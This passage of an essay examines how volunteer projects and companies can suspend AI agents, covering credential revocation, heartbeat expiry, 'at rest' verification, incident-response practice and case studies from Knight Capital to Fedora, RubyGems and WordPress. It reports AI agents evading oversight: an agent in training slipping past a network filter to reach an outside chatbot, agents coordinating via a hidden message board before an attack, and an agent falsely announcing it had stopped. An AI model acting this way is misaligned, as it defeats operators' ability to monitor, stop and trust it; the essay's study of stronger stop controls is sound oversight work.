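- The receiver acknowledges the notice.
- The receiver stores it.
- Every gateway starts to enforce it.
- No forbidden action takes effect during a set observation period.

They would call the withdrawal complete only after the last stage, and only for the gateways and period that somebody actually checked.

Liu and colleagues also tried this with a live agent working on ten file and database tasks, twice each. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 requests it made after the withdrawal. With the connection cut, they allowed 344 requests, which made 145 changes.

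### Stopping when the signal stops

A third method needs no notice. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), a parent agent sends its sub-agents a signed, time-stamped message, or "heartbeat", every few seconds. A sub-agent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it asks a service for access. The service checks the signature with a key it already has and compares the timestamp with its own clock. When the operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents' credentials expire.

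If heartbeats are sent every 10 seconds and accepted for up to 30 seconds, a sub-agent can continue for at most 40 seconds after its parent stops, plus any clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. In a test with five sub-agents run by a live model, sub-agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds after the parent stopped. Those tokens would have kept working for most of an hour. With heartbeats on a faster setting, the sub-agents made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In a four-level tree of 49 agents, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within about 16 seconds.

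The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of heartbeats, because nobody withdrew the ordinary tokens. Heartbeats also create a risk of wrongful suspension, since a service cannot tell a lost message from a deliberate stop. In Deochake's simulations, when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. Reducing the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 would cut the longest delay from 40 seconds to 20, but in the simulations it raised wrongful refusals to 1.11%.

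Whoever controls the heartbeats can suspend the agents by stopping the heartbeats. In this design, the operator controls them, so the method would not help a volunteer project when an agent's operator does not answer. The project would have to issue the heartbeats itself and require them for access to its site.

### Sub-agents that serve someone else

Cutting off every agent below a suspended parent can stop work that is still authorized. Suppose one of the website's link checkers also works for a second project, which has given it separate permission. *VERA* (2026) would require a withdrawal to name the delegation it ends, and would leave an agent active if it still had valid permission by another route. Zhu and Wang add that the link checker must formally switch to the second project's permission before it continues. Otherwise it might finish the suspended agent's work while appearing to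 act for someone else.

The opposite mistake is to miss a sub-agent that is offline. In a separate paper, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) note that withdrawing a parent's authority does not necessarily cancel a permission saved further down the chain. They propose that services check an agent's whole line of delegation when it tries to act. This requires a record of who delegated what to whom.

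### Work already under way

Queued work is easy to cancel if the holder can find the queue, but work in progress is harder. In all six frameworks, Khan recorded actions that occurred after a cancellation, typically because the framework had stopped waiting for a tool but had not stopped the tool itself.

Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, two of them about cancellation. In one, a workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. The reports show that ordinary users encounter these problems, but not how often.

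Khan's solution is to require every action to pass through a gate outside the framework. After a run is cancelled, the gate blocks any further actions from it. In the live-model runs, no action went through during a pause when the gate was in place. The gate added about a millisecond to each change. It can't block actions that bypass it, so someone still has to make sure that no tool has a separate connection to the outside world.

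*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes building a stop into the program around a model. After a stop, the program starts no new tools or model requests, withdraws any open requests for approval and stops the helper agents. Tests confirmed all of this, although one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs and the developers never found out why.

When a stop closed a request for approval, the program sent the model a message that the action had been denied and should not be retried, although no person had made that decision. An agent that returned from suspension with this message in its history might treat permitted work as forbidden. Khan found a different problem in two of the frameworks, where an agent that resumed after a pause repeated an action it had already completed.

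### When has an agent come to rest?

Zhu and Wang's paper on long-running agents defines rest in relation to one grant of authority, such as a project's decision to let an agent edit its site. The agent is at rest when no service can accept another protected action under that grant. Showing this takes four things:

- The issuer has retired the grant and will issue nothing more under it.
- Every service where the agent could act has put up a barrier against the old grant.
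- The records account for every action accepted before the barriers went up, and for every message then in transit.
- Any work that continues has separate, valid permission.

A suspension can meet the definition even if some programs are still running, the task is unfinished and the damage has not been undone. Several signs that a holder might mistake for success are not enough to meet it.

| What the holder sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
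|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Work already prepared or passed on may go ahead |
| The agent's program exits | That one program has stopped | Remote tasks, timers and queued messages may run |
| The issuer withdraws a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials derived from it may still work |
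| One service reports no outstanding work | That service is clear | A message may be on its way from another service |

Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: at rest, not at rest and indeterminate. They never accept silence, a timeout or the agent's own word as proof of rest. Excluding the agent's word is sensible, because an agent in *Agents of Chaos* announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied whenever someone new addressed it.

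The system was tested in 17 cases on a local machine. In the central comparison, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged an order to cancel it, and then presented it anyway. The action went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and in the one run that retired the grant but put up no barrier. The system refused the action in both runs that retired the grant and put up a barrier, in another run after a restart, and in another where a program had started before the suspension and held outdated information.

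The other ten cases covered problems such as missing evidence, unfinished work and record-keeping. All 17 came out as expected. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. However, the actions were harmless entries in a file, and the test involved no outside service. The test shows that the barrier made the difference in this design, but not how often real suspensions fail.

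By this standard, a volunteer project can establish that an agent is at rest on the project's own site. It will usually have to record "indeterminate" for the operator's computer and other sites, because it receives no evidence from them.

### Repairing the damage

People can also use the list of actions accepted before the barriers went up to identify what they may need to repair. Zhu and Wang treat repair as separate work that needs its own authorization. At Fedora, different people were responsible for repairing the bug reports and the installer.

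Suspending an agent may also do damage. In one of Perez's scenarios, halting an agent leaves desalination plants out of action for days, and the people who depend on them have no other water supply. Whoever suspends an agent that runs an essential service needs to arrange for someone to take over.

### From the decision to the credentials

In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent obeyed a shutdown order from an impostor, so any system that accepts stop orders has to verify who sent them. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, gateways accepted only withdrawals with valid signatures, and message numbers kept an old message from overriding a newer one.

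A signature identifies who sent an order but does not show that the sender was entitled to give it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap on the agent's side, where current protocols can confirm that an agent had technical permission to act but not whose legal authority it acted under. If a committee decides on suspensions, the person who controls the credentials needs a way to confirm that the committee made the decision.

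The person who controls the agent's credentials also has to receive the decision. Suppose the website's committee votes at 14:00 to suspend the agent, but the only volunteer who can withdraw its tokens reads the message at 20:00. By then the agent has had six more hours to act, and if the volunteer blocks renewal but lets the current 60-minute token expire, it may have almost seven. If the volunteer has no duty to follow the committee, the vote may change nothing. A project that gives a group the power to suspend an agent also has to settle who controls each credential, how a decision reaches them and whether they must carry it out.

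## What does slow suspension cost, and where does the time go?

By the time a committee's decision reaches the person who can carry it out, a harmful agent has usually been at work for a while. The period from its first harmful act to the end of the trouble has five stages:

1. Noticing ends when somebody sees a sign that something is wrong.
2. Recognizing ends when somebody understands the problem well enough to ask for a suspension.
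3. Deciding ends when a holder, or enough holders, order one.
4. Executing ends when the agent can no longer act.
5. Cleaning up ends when people have repaired what they can.

The agent can do new damage during the first four stages. A voting rule directly changes only the third.

Suppose an agent that helps maintain a volunteer project's website starts adding a bad link every five minutes. After a reader reports one, a maintainer needs an hour to see the pattern. A single person with authority to suspend the agent would then decide in five minutes, while a committee would take two hours. Blocking the agent takes another ten minutes. The table shows how many bad links the agent adds before it stops.

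| When the reader notices | One holder decides | Committee votes |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 hours | 87 | 110 |
| After 30 minutes | 21 | 44 |

The vote adds 23 links in both rows, which increases the damage by about a quarter when the reader is slow and more than doubles it when the reader is quick. Voting therefore takes up a larger share of the remaining delay as a project gets better at noticing trouble. At Fedora, 15 days passed between the first reassigned bug and the discovery, so a one-day vote would have added about 7% to the delay.

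The stages affect one another a little. A maintainer who has to persuade five colleagues may spend longer gathering evidence before asking for a suspension. Adding holders can also help a project notice problems sooner, because more people are watching, but it gets that benefit even if each holder can act alone.

### Knight Capital

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading system. The system contained no AI, but like an agent it acted through its operator's accounts, much faster than people could follow. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

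The system passed customers' orders to the exchanges, splitting them up where necessary. In late July, Knight installed new code on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The old function had counted completed trades so that it would know when to stop, but Knight moved the counting elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades.

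The first warnings were 97 emails that Knight's systems sent to staff starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw almost immediately that a large position was building in one account. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the large one came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display it, and the limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders.

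Knight had no procedures for such an incident, though it needed no vote to stop the system. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

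Each minute cost Knight about $10 million on average. At that rate, taking another ten minutes to find three people to approve a shutdown would have added about $100 million. This is a rough estimate, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed its unwanted positions. Stopping the system did not cancel the trades, which left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and bets against other shares worth about $3.15 billion. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

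One of Knight's trading groups already had a faster method. Its software automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed a set limit on profit and loss, but the system that failed had no such cutoff.

The SEC also found that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the incident. This is a good argument for requiring two people to agree before a system starts, when a short wait does little harm, but not before anyone stops a system that is losing $10 million a minute. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first under its rule on controlling automated access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

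### Authority given in advance

Much of incident response, the practice of handling computer failures and attacks, consists of deciding in advance who may act. The current version of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's widely used guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). According to the guide, most organizations' policies state which roles have the authority to confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior leaders may keep the decision on drastic steps, such as shutting down a critical service.

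A volunteer project could divide the power in the same way. It might let any administrator block an agent that edits pages, and have the steering committee decide whether to stop an agent that the whole site depends on.

Nelson and colleagues also suggest that organizations consider naming a lead for each incident. Engineers often call this person the incident commander, a term borrowed from the emergency services. According to Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), the commander keeps track of the situation, assigns the work and holds every role that nobody else has taken on. Only the people assigned to operations may change the system, which prevents uncoordinated repairs. Others can advise the commander, but the commander does not need their votes.

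The handbook advises stopping the damage first, then restoring service, and preserving the evidence so that people can find the cause later. Containing an incident before diagnosing it still requires some evidence. Nelson and colleagues recommend a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred and to estimate its severity and urgency. The holder of suspension authority needs to know that the agent is doing harm, but can find out why afterwards. Kevin Fenzi, for example, could remove the Fedora account's rights while three explanations of its behavior were still open.

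Written criteria can shorten the decision further. Nelson and colleagues note that people choose containment measures more easily and quickly when they have criteria and procedures to follow. A wiki's editors might decide that an administrator should suspend any agent that adds three invented citations in a day. The administrator then only has to check the citations. The criteria can also cover how long the measure lasts, from an emergency fix that staff must remove within hours to a permanent one.

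An organization can also delegate the first response to software or to another company. Nelson and colleagues suggest configuring security tools to contain some threats automatically, and authorizing internet and cloud providers to act against certain attacks on the organization's behalf. Both could help a small project whose administrators are all asleep. But an automatic rule can trigger when it shouldn't or fail to trigger when it should, so people should still be able to choose and carry out containment manually.

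The guide assumes an organization with managers, paid staff and supplier contracts. In a volunteer project, appointing an incident commander saves no time if nobody can reach the commander. Some of the guide's simpler advice may be more useful, such as giving outsiders a way to report problems and taking their reports seriously. For a wiki, this could mean a complaints page that readers can use without an account and that somebody checks every day.

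### Compound

Compound, a lending service that runs as programs on the Ethereum blockchain, shows what can happen when an organization requires a vote even in an emergency. Holders of its token, COMP, must approve changes to those programs. In late September 2021, a change they had approved introduced a fault into the rule for paying out COMP as a reward, which let some users claim far more than they were due.

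People noticed within hours. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, announced that nobody had the controls to switch off the payouts and that any change would have to go through a seven-day process. Even with unanimous support, a change needed two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day wait before it could take effect.

During that week, a few days after the fault's discovery, somebody used a function open to everyone to move more COMP into the faulty program, putting further tokens worth tens of millions of dollars within reach of claimants. Compound had an emergency group that could pause some functions, but not the payouts. The faulty program held only tokens set aside for rewards, so users' deposits were safe.

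The waiting periods gave users time to inspect a change and withdraw their money before it took effect, which offered some protection from a hostile or careless majority. They did not prevent this mistake, since the faulty rule had passed through the same process. Compound's process imposed the same delay on pausing the payouts for a few days as on rewriting the rule behind them, although a pause would have been a much smaller step.

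### DigiCert

A group can also vote on rules before an emergency and leave one party to carry them out. Websites use digital certificates to prove their identity to visitors' browsers. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, votes on the rules that issuers follow. Those rules give an issuer 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it learns that it did not properly check whether the customer controlled the web address.

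In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest issuers, found that it had omitted an underscore from some of these checks. The underscore keeps the check's record from being confused with a real site's name. On July 29 the company told customers it would revoke tens of thousands of certificates within a day.

DigiCert did not have to ask the other members whether the mistake was serious enough, but carrying out the rule was difficult. Many customers objected that they could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting their services. One customer, the health benefit software company Alegeus Technologies, obtained a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Utah. DigiCert then gave customers in exceptional circumstances until August 3 to replace their certificates.

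Because the rule had been agreed beforehand, deciding took almost no time, but carrying out the decision took up to five days instead of one. Noticing the omission took far longer than either, about five years, since it dated from 2019.

The rule was also strict. The missing underscore was not evidence that anyone had obtained a certificate for somebody else's site, and a committee looking at this case alone might well have allowed more time. But an issuer free to judge its own mistakes has a reason to find them minor, especially when customers are angry. A volunteer project that votes on criteria for suspending agents faces a similar choice. Criteria that leave room for judgment may restart the argument in every case, but criteria that leave none will sometimes require an administrator to stop an agent that most members would have left running.

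### OpenAI's 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI published a much shorter time for stopping its own models. *Control Room* says a central system tracks the models at work across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $6 million in 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds start after somebody has made the decision, so the figure measures only execution. It applies to OpenAI's research work, not to agents that customers run.

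An incident two months earlier shows how much the figure leaves out. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 20, an agent in training used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

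The agent had access for roughly 162 minutes, 147 of them after somebody had acknowledged the alert. Stan does not report what staff were doing in that time. A 35-second halt would have saved nearly all of it if they decided quickly and then struggled to end the run, but almost none if they were working out what the alert meant or assumed that the automatic stop had worked.

OpenAI had been much slower to notice the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that the company's employees did not know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". It has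 since expanded the monitoring and set it to escalate possible problems automatically. The difference between 35 seconds and two and a half hours is tiny compared with the several months in which the agents' cooperation went unnoticed.

A volunteer project may already be able to match the 35 seconds on its own site, where an administrator can block an account in a few clicks. It is much less likely to have an alert that goes off after 12 minutes or someone on duty to acknowledge it.

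Control Room also stops the models' output if the system itself fails. OpenAI accepts the risk of interrupting research needlessly to avoid running models it cannot stop. That tradeoff is probably good for a training run, which staff can restart later, but it would be worse for an agent that other people rely on from minute to minute.

### Damage from haste

A holder who does not yet understand a problem is usually safer stopping the agent than trying to fix it while it runs. A quick repair can make an incident worse, as it did when Knight's staff misunderstood the cause and removed the new code from seven healthy servers. Disconnecting the system would have stopped the bad orders whichever server was at fault, though customers' genuine orders would have had to wait or go through another route.

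But stopping an agent can destroy evidence, because shutting down the computer it runs on may erase whatever was in memory. Nelson and colleagues treat the data collected during an incident as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution. They advise organizations to balance quick recovery against the need to observe an attacker or investigate more thoroughly.

Some organizations let an attack continue in an isolated environment so they can watch it. Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems in the meantime. They recommend talking to the legal department first.

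A volunteer project can usually suspend an agent quickly without losing evidence. Blocking a wiki account leaves its past edits in the public record, and Wikipedia's editors could still question TomWikiAssist after blocking it.

A quick suspension may also end the investigation too soon. Nelson and colleagues caution that a superficial search for other affected systems can allow an incident to continue elsewhere unnoticed. An administrator who blocks the one account named in a complaint and closes the case may miss three others run by the same operator. The administrator can block the first account and keep looking, since waiting to block it would not help find the others.

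Haste does more harm when people depend on what is being stopped. DigiCert's customers had done nothing wrong, but visitors would have been unable to reach their websites. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the affected system is, how the disruption affects its work and how easily the organization can recover. By those measures, a wiki can suspend a link-checking agent on fairly weak evidence, because checking links can wait a day. It should have better evidence, or a substitute ready to take over, before suspending the agent that removes spam from every page.

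A quick suspension is less disruptive when a substitute has been prepared in advance. DigiCert customers whose software could replace certificates automatically had little reason to worry about a 24-hour deadline, but those who had to replace them by hand on hundreds of machines had good reason to seek legal help.

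## How has the power to suspend been misused?

Anyone who can suspend a harmful agent within a minute can suspend a harmless one just as quickly. There is little public record so far of agents being wrongly suspended, but open source projects have argued for years about removing people's access. In three well-documented disputes, an elected committee (Fedora), the nonprofit that ran the servers (RubyGems) and one man (WordPress) held that power. All three disputes became known because somebody complained loudly in public, so they show how the power can be misused but not how often it is.

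### Fedora's steering committee

In December 2024, FESCo, Fedora's elected engineering committee, revoked the "proven packager" status that a contributor had held for more than a decade. The status allows its holder to change other people's packages. FESCo had received private complaints that the contributor was using it outside the rules and that other maintainers had to deal with the results.

According to Seyman (2026), in *public ticket with a summary of the provenpackager revocation discussion*, FESCo's members discussed the complaints in private and decided by secret vote. They then announced the decision publicly, named the packager, and wrote that the packager had carried on despite several warnings. Months later, committee member Zbigniew Jędrzejewski-Szmek explained on Fedora's developer list that the warnings consisted of FESCo twice asking one of its members to talk to the packager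 in person. FESCo had never sent a written warning with specific terms.

The announcement caused an uproar. In LWN's *Comments on "FESCo provenpackager sanction causes problems"* (2024), a FESCo member posting as decathorpe defended the decision, arguing that the rules were clear and that nobody disputed the packager had broken them many times. Decathorpe also considered the penalty mild, since anyone who stops contributing for six months loses the same status. A commenter called AdamW, apparently the Adam Williamson who later investigated the agent at Fedora, replied that the decision might be entirely justified but that nobody outside FESCo could tell. AdamW saw no reason to hurry after ten years in which the packager "hasn't burned the project down yet". Another commenter thought FESCo should have prepared its evidence for publication and let the packager read and answer it before announcing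 anything. Two others complained that a committee member with a personal stake had not stepped aside.

The Fedora Council, a separate body that can overrule FESCo, stepped in within days. According to the minutes of the Fedora Council (2024), its members held a video call to understand what had happened, but for transparency they left any decision to a written meeting on December 18. They voted six to none, with two abstentions, to ask FESCo to restore the packager's rights while the Council investigated. One person who replied to the request, which was Matthew Miller's *Please hold on proven packager decision*, agreed to it but could not carry it out, so someone addressed as "kevin", presumably Kevin Fenzi, had to put the packager back in the group.

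After a five-month investigation, the Council overturned the removal on May 22, 2025, and apologized. It found that FESCo had no specific policy for removing this status and had given no formal warning. It also found that two of Fedora's written guidelines conflicted, one for proven packagers and one for the teams that adapt Fedora to different processors. That weakens decathorpe's claim that the rules were clear. But the Council did not say whether the packager had broken the rules, and some contributors resented this. One of them, Michael Gruber, called it "case closed for formal reasons". Jędrzejewski-Szmek agreed that formal reasons had decided the matter, but thought this was right.

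The details are still secret. In April 2026, Emmanuel Seyman asked the Council to publish a summary and the voting record, because Fedora's contributors had since voted in several FESCo elections without knowing how the candidates had voted. The Council refused that summer, saying the people involved had expected privacy. It promised a better policy on conflicts of interest instead. A draft already existed, but nobody had done substantial work on it since July 2025.

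FESCo decided by a collective vote, but that did not make the procedure fair. Every member had heard the complaints, and none had a formal reply from the packager. Adding voters gives little protection when they have heard the same side. Because the ballot was secret, no member had to defend their vote to the people who had elected them.

### Ruby Central and the RubyGems maintainers

Ruby programmers install packages of code, called gems, with two programs, RubyGems and Bundler. The gems come from RubyGems.org, a website that the nonprofit Ruby Central operates. A small group of maintainers, some volunteers and some paid by Ruby Central, looked after the two programs for years. The code for the programs and the controls for the website were under the same GitHub account, so whoever ran that account had power over both.

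In September 2025, Ruby Central took over the RubyGems GitHub account and removed several maintainers from it. *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (Schneeman, 2026) describes the events in the most detail, using GitHub's access logs and more than 20 hours of interviews and follow-up. Schneeman joined Ruby Central's open source committee a month after the removals and wrote the report on its behalf. *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025) gives more of the maintainers' side.

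Ruby Central wanted to end André Arko's and Samuel Giddins's access. Giddins had resigned from a full-time job there. Arko had left an advisory role in June but was still on call for emergencies. In August the two released rv, a tool that could one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. Arko had also offered to waive the usual fee of about $50,000 a year for the on-call work in exchange for the website's access logs, which contain personal information. Ruby Central concluded that the offer crossed ethical and legal lines. Arko has since written that he has no interest in anyone's personal data, "commercially or otherwise", and told Brockmeier that he and Giddins had clearly said they would stay on as maintainers of the open source programs.

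Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, did not have permission to remove anyone, so he had to ask Hiroshi Shibata, a maintainer who could. The table is based on the logs and Schneeman's account, with times in UTC.

| Date in September 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | Shibata removes Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde, as top-level administrators and invites Haught to become one |
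| 14 | Emde proposes written rules under which the maintainers would vote on removals |
| 16 | Shibata gives all three their access back at Ruby Central's request, and Haught keeps his |
| 17 | Four developers tell Haught on a call that no Ruby Central employee should keep such access |
| 18, 17:56 | After a decision by Ruby Central's board, Haught removes Arko, Giddins, Emde and David Rodríguez |
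| 18, 18:47 | Haught apologizes for having removed all of their access by accident |
| 18, 23:21 | A colleague invites Emde back, and Shibata cancels the invitation 14 minutes later |

Two of these steps were partly mistakes. On September 10, Shibata acted sooner than Haught had intended, because Haught had not made clear whether he was describing a plan or asking for action. On September 18, Haught meant to reduce the four's permissions but picked an option that removed them from everything under the account. GitHub has no way to undo this, so an administrator has to send each person a new invitation, which they then have to accept. Haught could not find the button for sending one, and it took more than five hours to work out that he first had to give himself another permission.

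Ruby Central had locked out Rodríguez, who had written more of Bundler's code than anyone else, though it had never meant to lose him. He turned down his invitation. Ruby Central had set out to remove Arko but failed to remove all of his access. On September 30, Arko told Haught that he could still get into the website's production systems because nobody had changed the shared passwords. Ruby Central later found no evidence of any damage.

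Ruby Central gave poor notice throughout. Eight minutes after the removals of September 18, Haught emailed Arko and Giddins that they had lost access to the website's production systems, given their departure. He did not mention GitHub, or that the board meant to restore their right to change code once they had signed an agreement. Emde and Rodríguez got no prepared explanation. Over the following hours, Ruby Central also removed 15 developers from various teams, mostly because they had been inactive for years, but did not tell them why. One of the 15, Ellen Dash, had been active that year and made the dispute public the next day, calling it "a hostile takeover".

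Ruby Central's *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* gives the official reason as protecting the gems from attacks on the software supply chain, as part of the board's legal duties. Many people in the Ruby community suspected pressure from a sponsor. One board member wrote that Ruby Central had faced a deadline to put controls in place or lose funding, and Arko says he heard directly that sponsors had wanted him out. Ruby Central denies this, and the security company Socket reported its October statement that there had been "no sponsor-imposed funding deadline". Schneeman found a message from August 26 in which Haught already planned to remove Arko, more than a week before the conference at which a sponsor supposedly set its terms. This is good evidence that the plan did not start at the conference, though worries about money may still have hurried it along.

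Nobody seriously disputes Ruby Central's authority over the website, but whether it had the right to take the code is harder to judge. Brockmeier found no sign that the maintainers had ever agreed to give Ruby Central control of the two programs, which had their own contributor policies. Schneeman replies that someone had held top-level access on Ruby Central's behalf until February 2025, when Arko removed that access. In Schneeman's view, the maintainers mainly objected to an administrator they had not chosen.

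On October 17, control of both programs' code passed to the team that develops the Ruby language. The former maintainers told Socket that nobody had consulted them. By then some of them were building a rival service, gem.coop. In *We want to move Ruby forward*, Arko (2025) complained that after more than six weeks, Ruby Central had not reversed any of its "temporary" changes. The break looks permanent, since one of the maintainers told Schneeman in January 2026 that they had all walked out and would not come "groveling back".

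### WordPress.org and WP Engine

More than 40% of the world's websites run on WordPress, a free program for building and managing sites. Site owners add features with plugins, most of which they download and update through WordPress.org. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded WordPress, personally owns that web address and manages the site. He also runs Automattic, which competes with WP Engine to sell WordPress hosting. WP Engine's chief executive, Heather Brunner, told the court that until recently she had thought a nonprofit foundation was behind WordPress.org.

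The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) describes the dispute, relying heavily on sworn statements from WP Engine's executives. In September 2024, Automattic asked WP Engine to sign a trademark license for 8% of its revenue, payable in money, staff time spent on WordPress, or both. According to Heather Brunner, WP Engine's chief executive, Automattic's finance chief threatened to "go to war" if WP Engine did not pay. WP Engine refused, and on September 23 it sent Automattic a legal letter demanding that Matt Mullenweg, Automattic's chief executive, stop disparaging it.

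A day later WP Engine found that it could no longer publish updates to its own plugins, without knowing why. On September 25 Mullenweg cut off its customers as well. They could no longer install or update any of the more than 50,000 plugins on WordPress.org from their own control panels, even to fix security holes. Mullenweg lifted the ban two days later, and WP Tavern's *Matt Mullenweg Announces Temporary Lifting of WP Engine Ban* quotes him as saying that this would give WP Engine time to set up its own copies. He restored the ban on October 1, when WP Engine already had a workaround running. WP Engine sued the next day. On October 12, WordPress.org took over one of WP Engine's plugins, which had more than two million active installations.

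Mullenweg argued that he owed WP Engine nothing. In *WP Engine is banned from WordPress.org* (2024), he wrote that the company lacked the trademark license it needed and would lose free access "pending their legal claims and litigation". He told the court that he had no contract with WP Engine to provide the service. He also accused the company of cutting its storage costs by turning off a core feature that saves old versions of a page, and of contributing only 40 hours of work a week to software that had made it rich. At the hearing, Automattic's lawyer argued that WP Engine had no right to use the WordPress trademark, according to Courthouse News.

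On December 10, 2024, 76 days after the ban on customers, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ordered Automattic and Mullenweg to restore WP Engine's access to what it had been on September 20. They also had to return the plugin and remove a checkbox that, according to 404 Media's *WordPress CEO Rage Quits Community Slack After Court Injunction*, made users denounce WP Engine before they could log in. The judge found that WP Engine would probably win its claim that Automattic had deliberately interfered with its contracts. Automattic had argued that WP Engine brought the harm on itself by building a business on a site it had no right to use. In a passage quoted by Silicon Republic, the judge answered that the defendants had targeted WP Engine "and no other competitor".

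The marketing news site PPC Land reports that new sign-ups at WP Engine fell by 29% in late September, while installations of a plugin for moving sites elsewhere rose by 375%. WP Engine also lost a client contract worth $40,000, according to WP Tavern.

The injunction was only preliminary. Automattic pointed out to TechRadar that the judge had ruled before either side had to hand over its documents. Later rulings have gone both ways:

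- **September 2025:** The judge dismissed the antitrust and attempted extortion claims, as PPC Land reported, but let most of the others go ahead. WP Engine was free to correct the antitrust claims and filed them again, according to Search Engine Journal's *WP Engine Vs Automattic & Mullenweg Is Back In Play*.
- **October 2025:** Automattic countersued for trademark infringement.
- **April 2026:** A magistrate judge found it plausible that Mullenweg had deleted relevant messages or let them disappear, according to Law360's *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al*.
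- **September 2026:** The antitrust claims survived a new attempt to dismiss them, though Automattic had seven wins of its own, as reported by Montti (2026), in *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*.
- **October 2026:** A judge was leaning against punishing Automattic over the messages, according to *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026).

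Two years after the ban, the two companies were therefore still in court, and no judge had finally decided whether it was lawful.

Events at Automattic in September 2026 show how personal the power is. The board voted to put CEO Matt Mullenweg on leave, as 404 Media's *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'* reported, but he was apparently back in charge within days. Even a longer absence would not by itself have given anyone else control of WordPress.org, because Mullenweg, not Automattic, owns the address.

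### Five kinds of misuse

The disputes involve five ways of misusing the power to remove someone. The accused have a defense in each case, and some are good.

| Kind of misuse | Clearest example | The answer to the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a rivalry | Mullenweg cut off a competitor of his own company | WP Engine used the site for free and had no trademark license |
| Acting on secret evidence | FESCo removed a packager's rights over private complaints | The complaints involved personal matters |
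| Punishing dissent | Mullenweg banned WP Engine two days after its legal letter | Nobody has to give free services to a company that is threatening legal action |
| Acting beyond one's remit | Ruby Central took over the programs as well as the website | One GitHub account controlled both |
| Honest mistake | Haught expelled four people when he meant to reduce their access | He apologized within the hour and tried to reverse it |

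A single removal can involve several of these problems. Ruby Central's case involved a mistaken click, a dispute over remit and a possible rivalry, since Arko and Giddins were working on a competing tool. Ruby Central also had an ordinary reason to act, because organizations normally withdraw access to their servers when staff leave. A rivalry is a reason to examine a suspension more closely, but it does not show that the suspension was wrong. A better test is whether the holder of the power treats others the same way, which is why it mattered to the judge that Automattic had singled out WP Engine.

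Unlike other misuses, honest mistakes involve no intent to harm, but the people affected cannot see intentions. By the time Haught apologized, the maintainers had already lost their access once that month without a proper explanation, and Schneeman thinks that some of them did not believe him. Schneeman recommends telling people what access they have lost, why, whether the change is permanent and whom they can ask, and informing their colleagues too. Schneeman also suggests that administrators announce a sensitive change in a shared channel before making it, so that somebody can object.

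Groups made two of the three decisions, one by FESCo and one by Ruby Central's board, which approved the removals. Requiring several people to agree would probably help most against suspensions motivated by rivalry or revenge, provided the other voters don't share the grudge. Mullenweg might have struggled to persuade a majority of independent trustees to cut off a competitor's customers. A vote helps much less when the evidence is secret, as in FESCo's case. A board can also vote unanimously for something it has no right to do, and its vote can't stop the person carrying out the decision from choosing the wrong option.

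### What carries over to agents

People lose more than permissions when a project removes them. Schneeman notes that removing a developer from a gem's list of owners also removes the gem's downloads from the developer's public profile, and that maintainers had come to see access as the way to get paid work. An agent has no career to damage, so a project has less reason to give it a hearing for the agent's sake.

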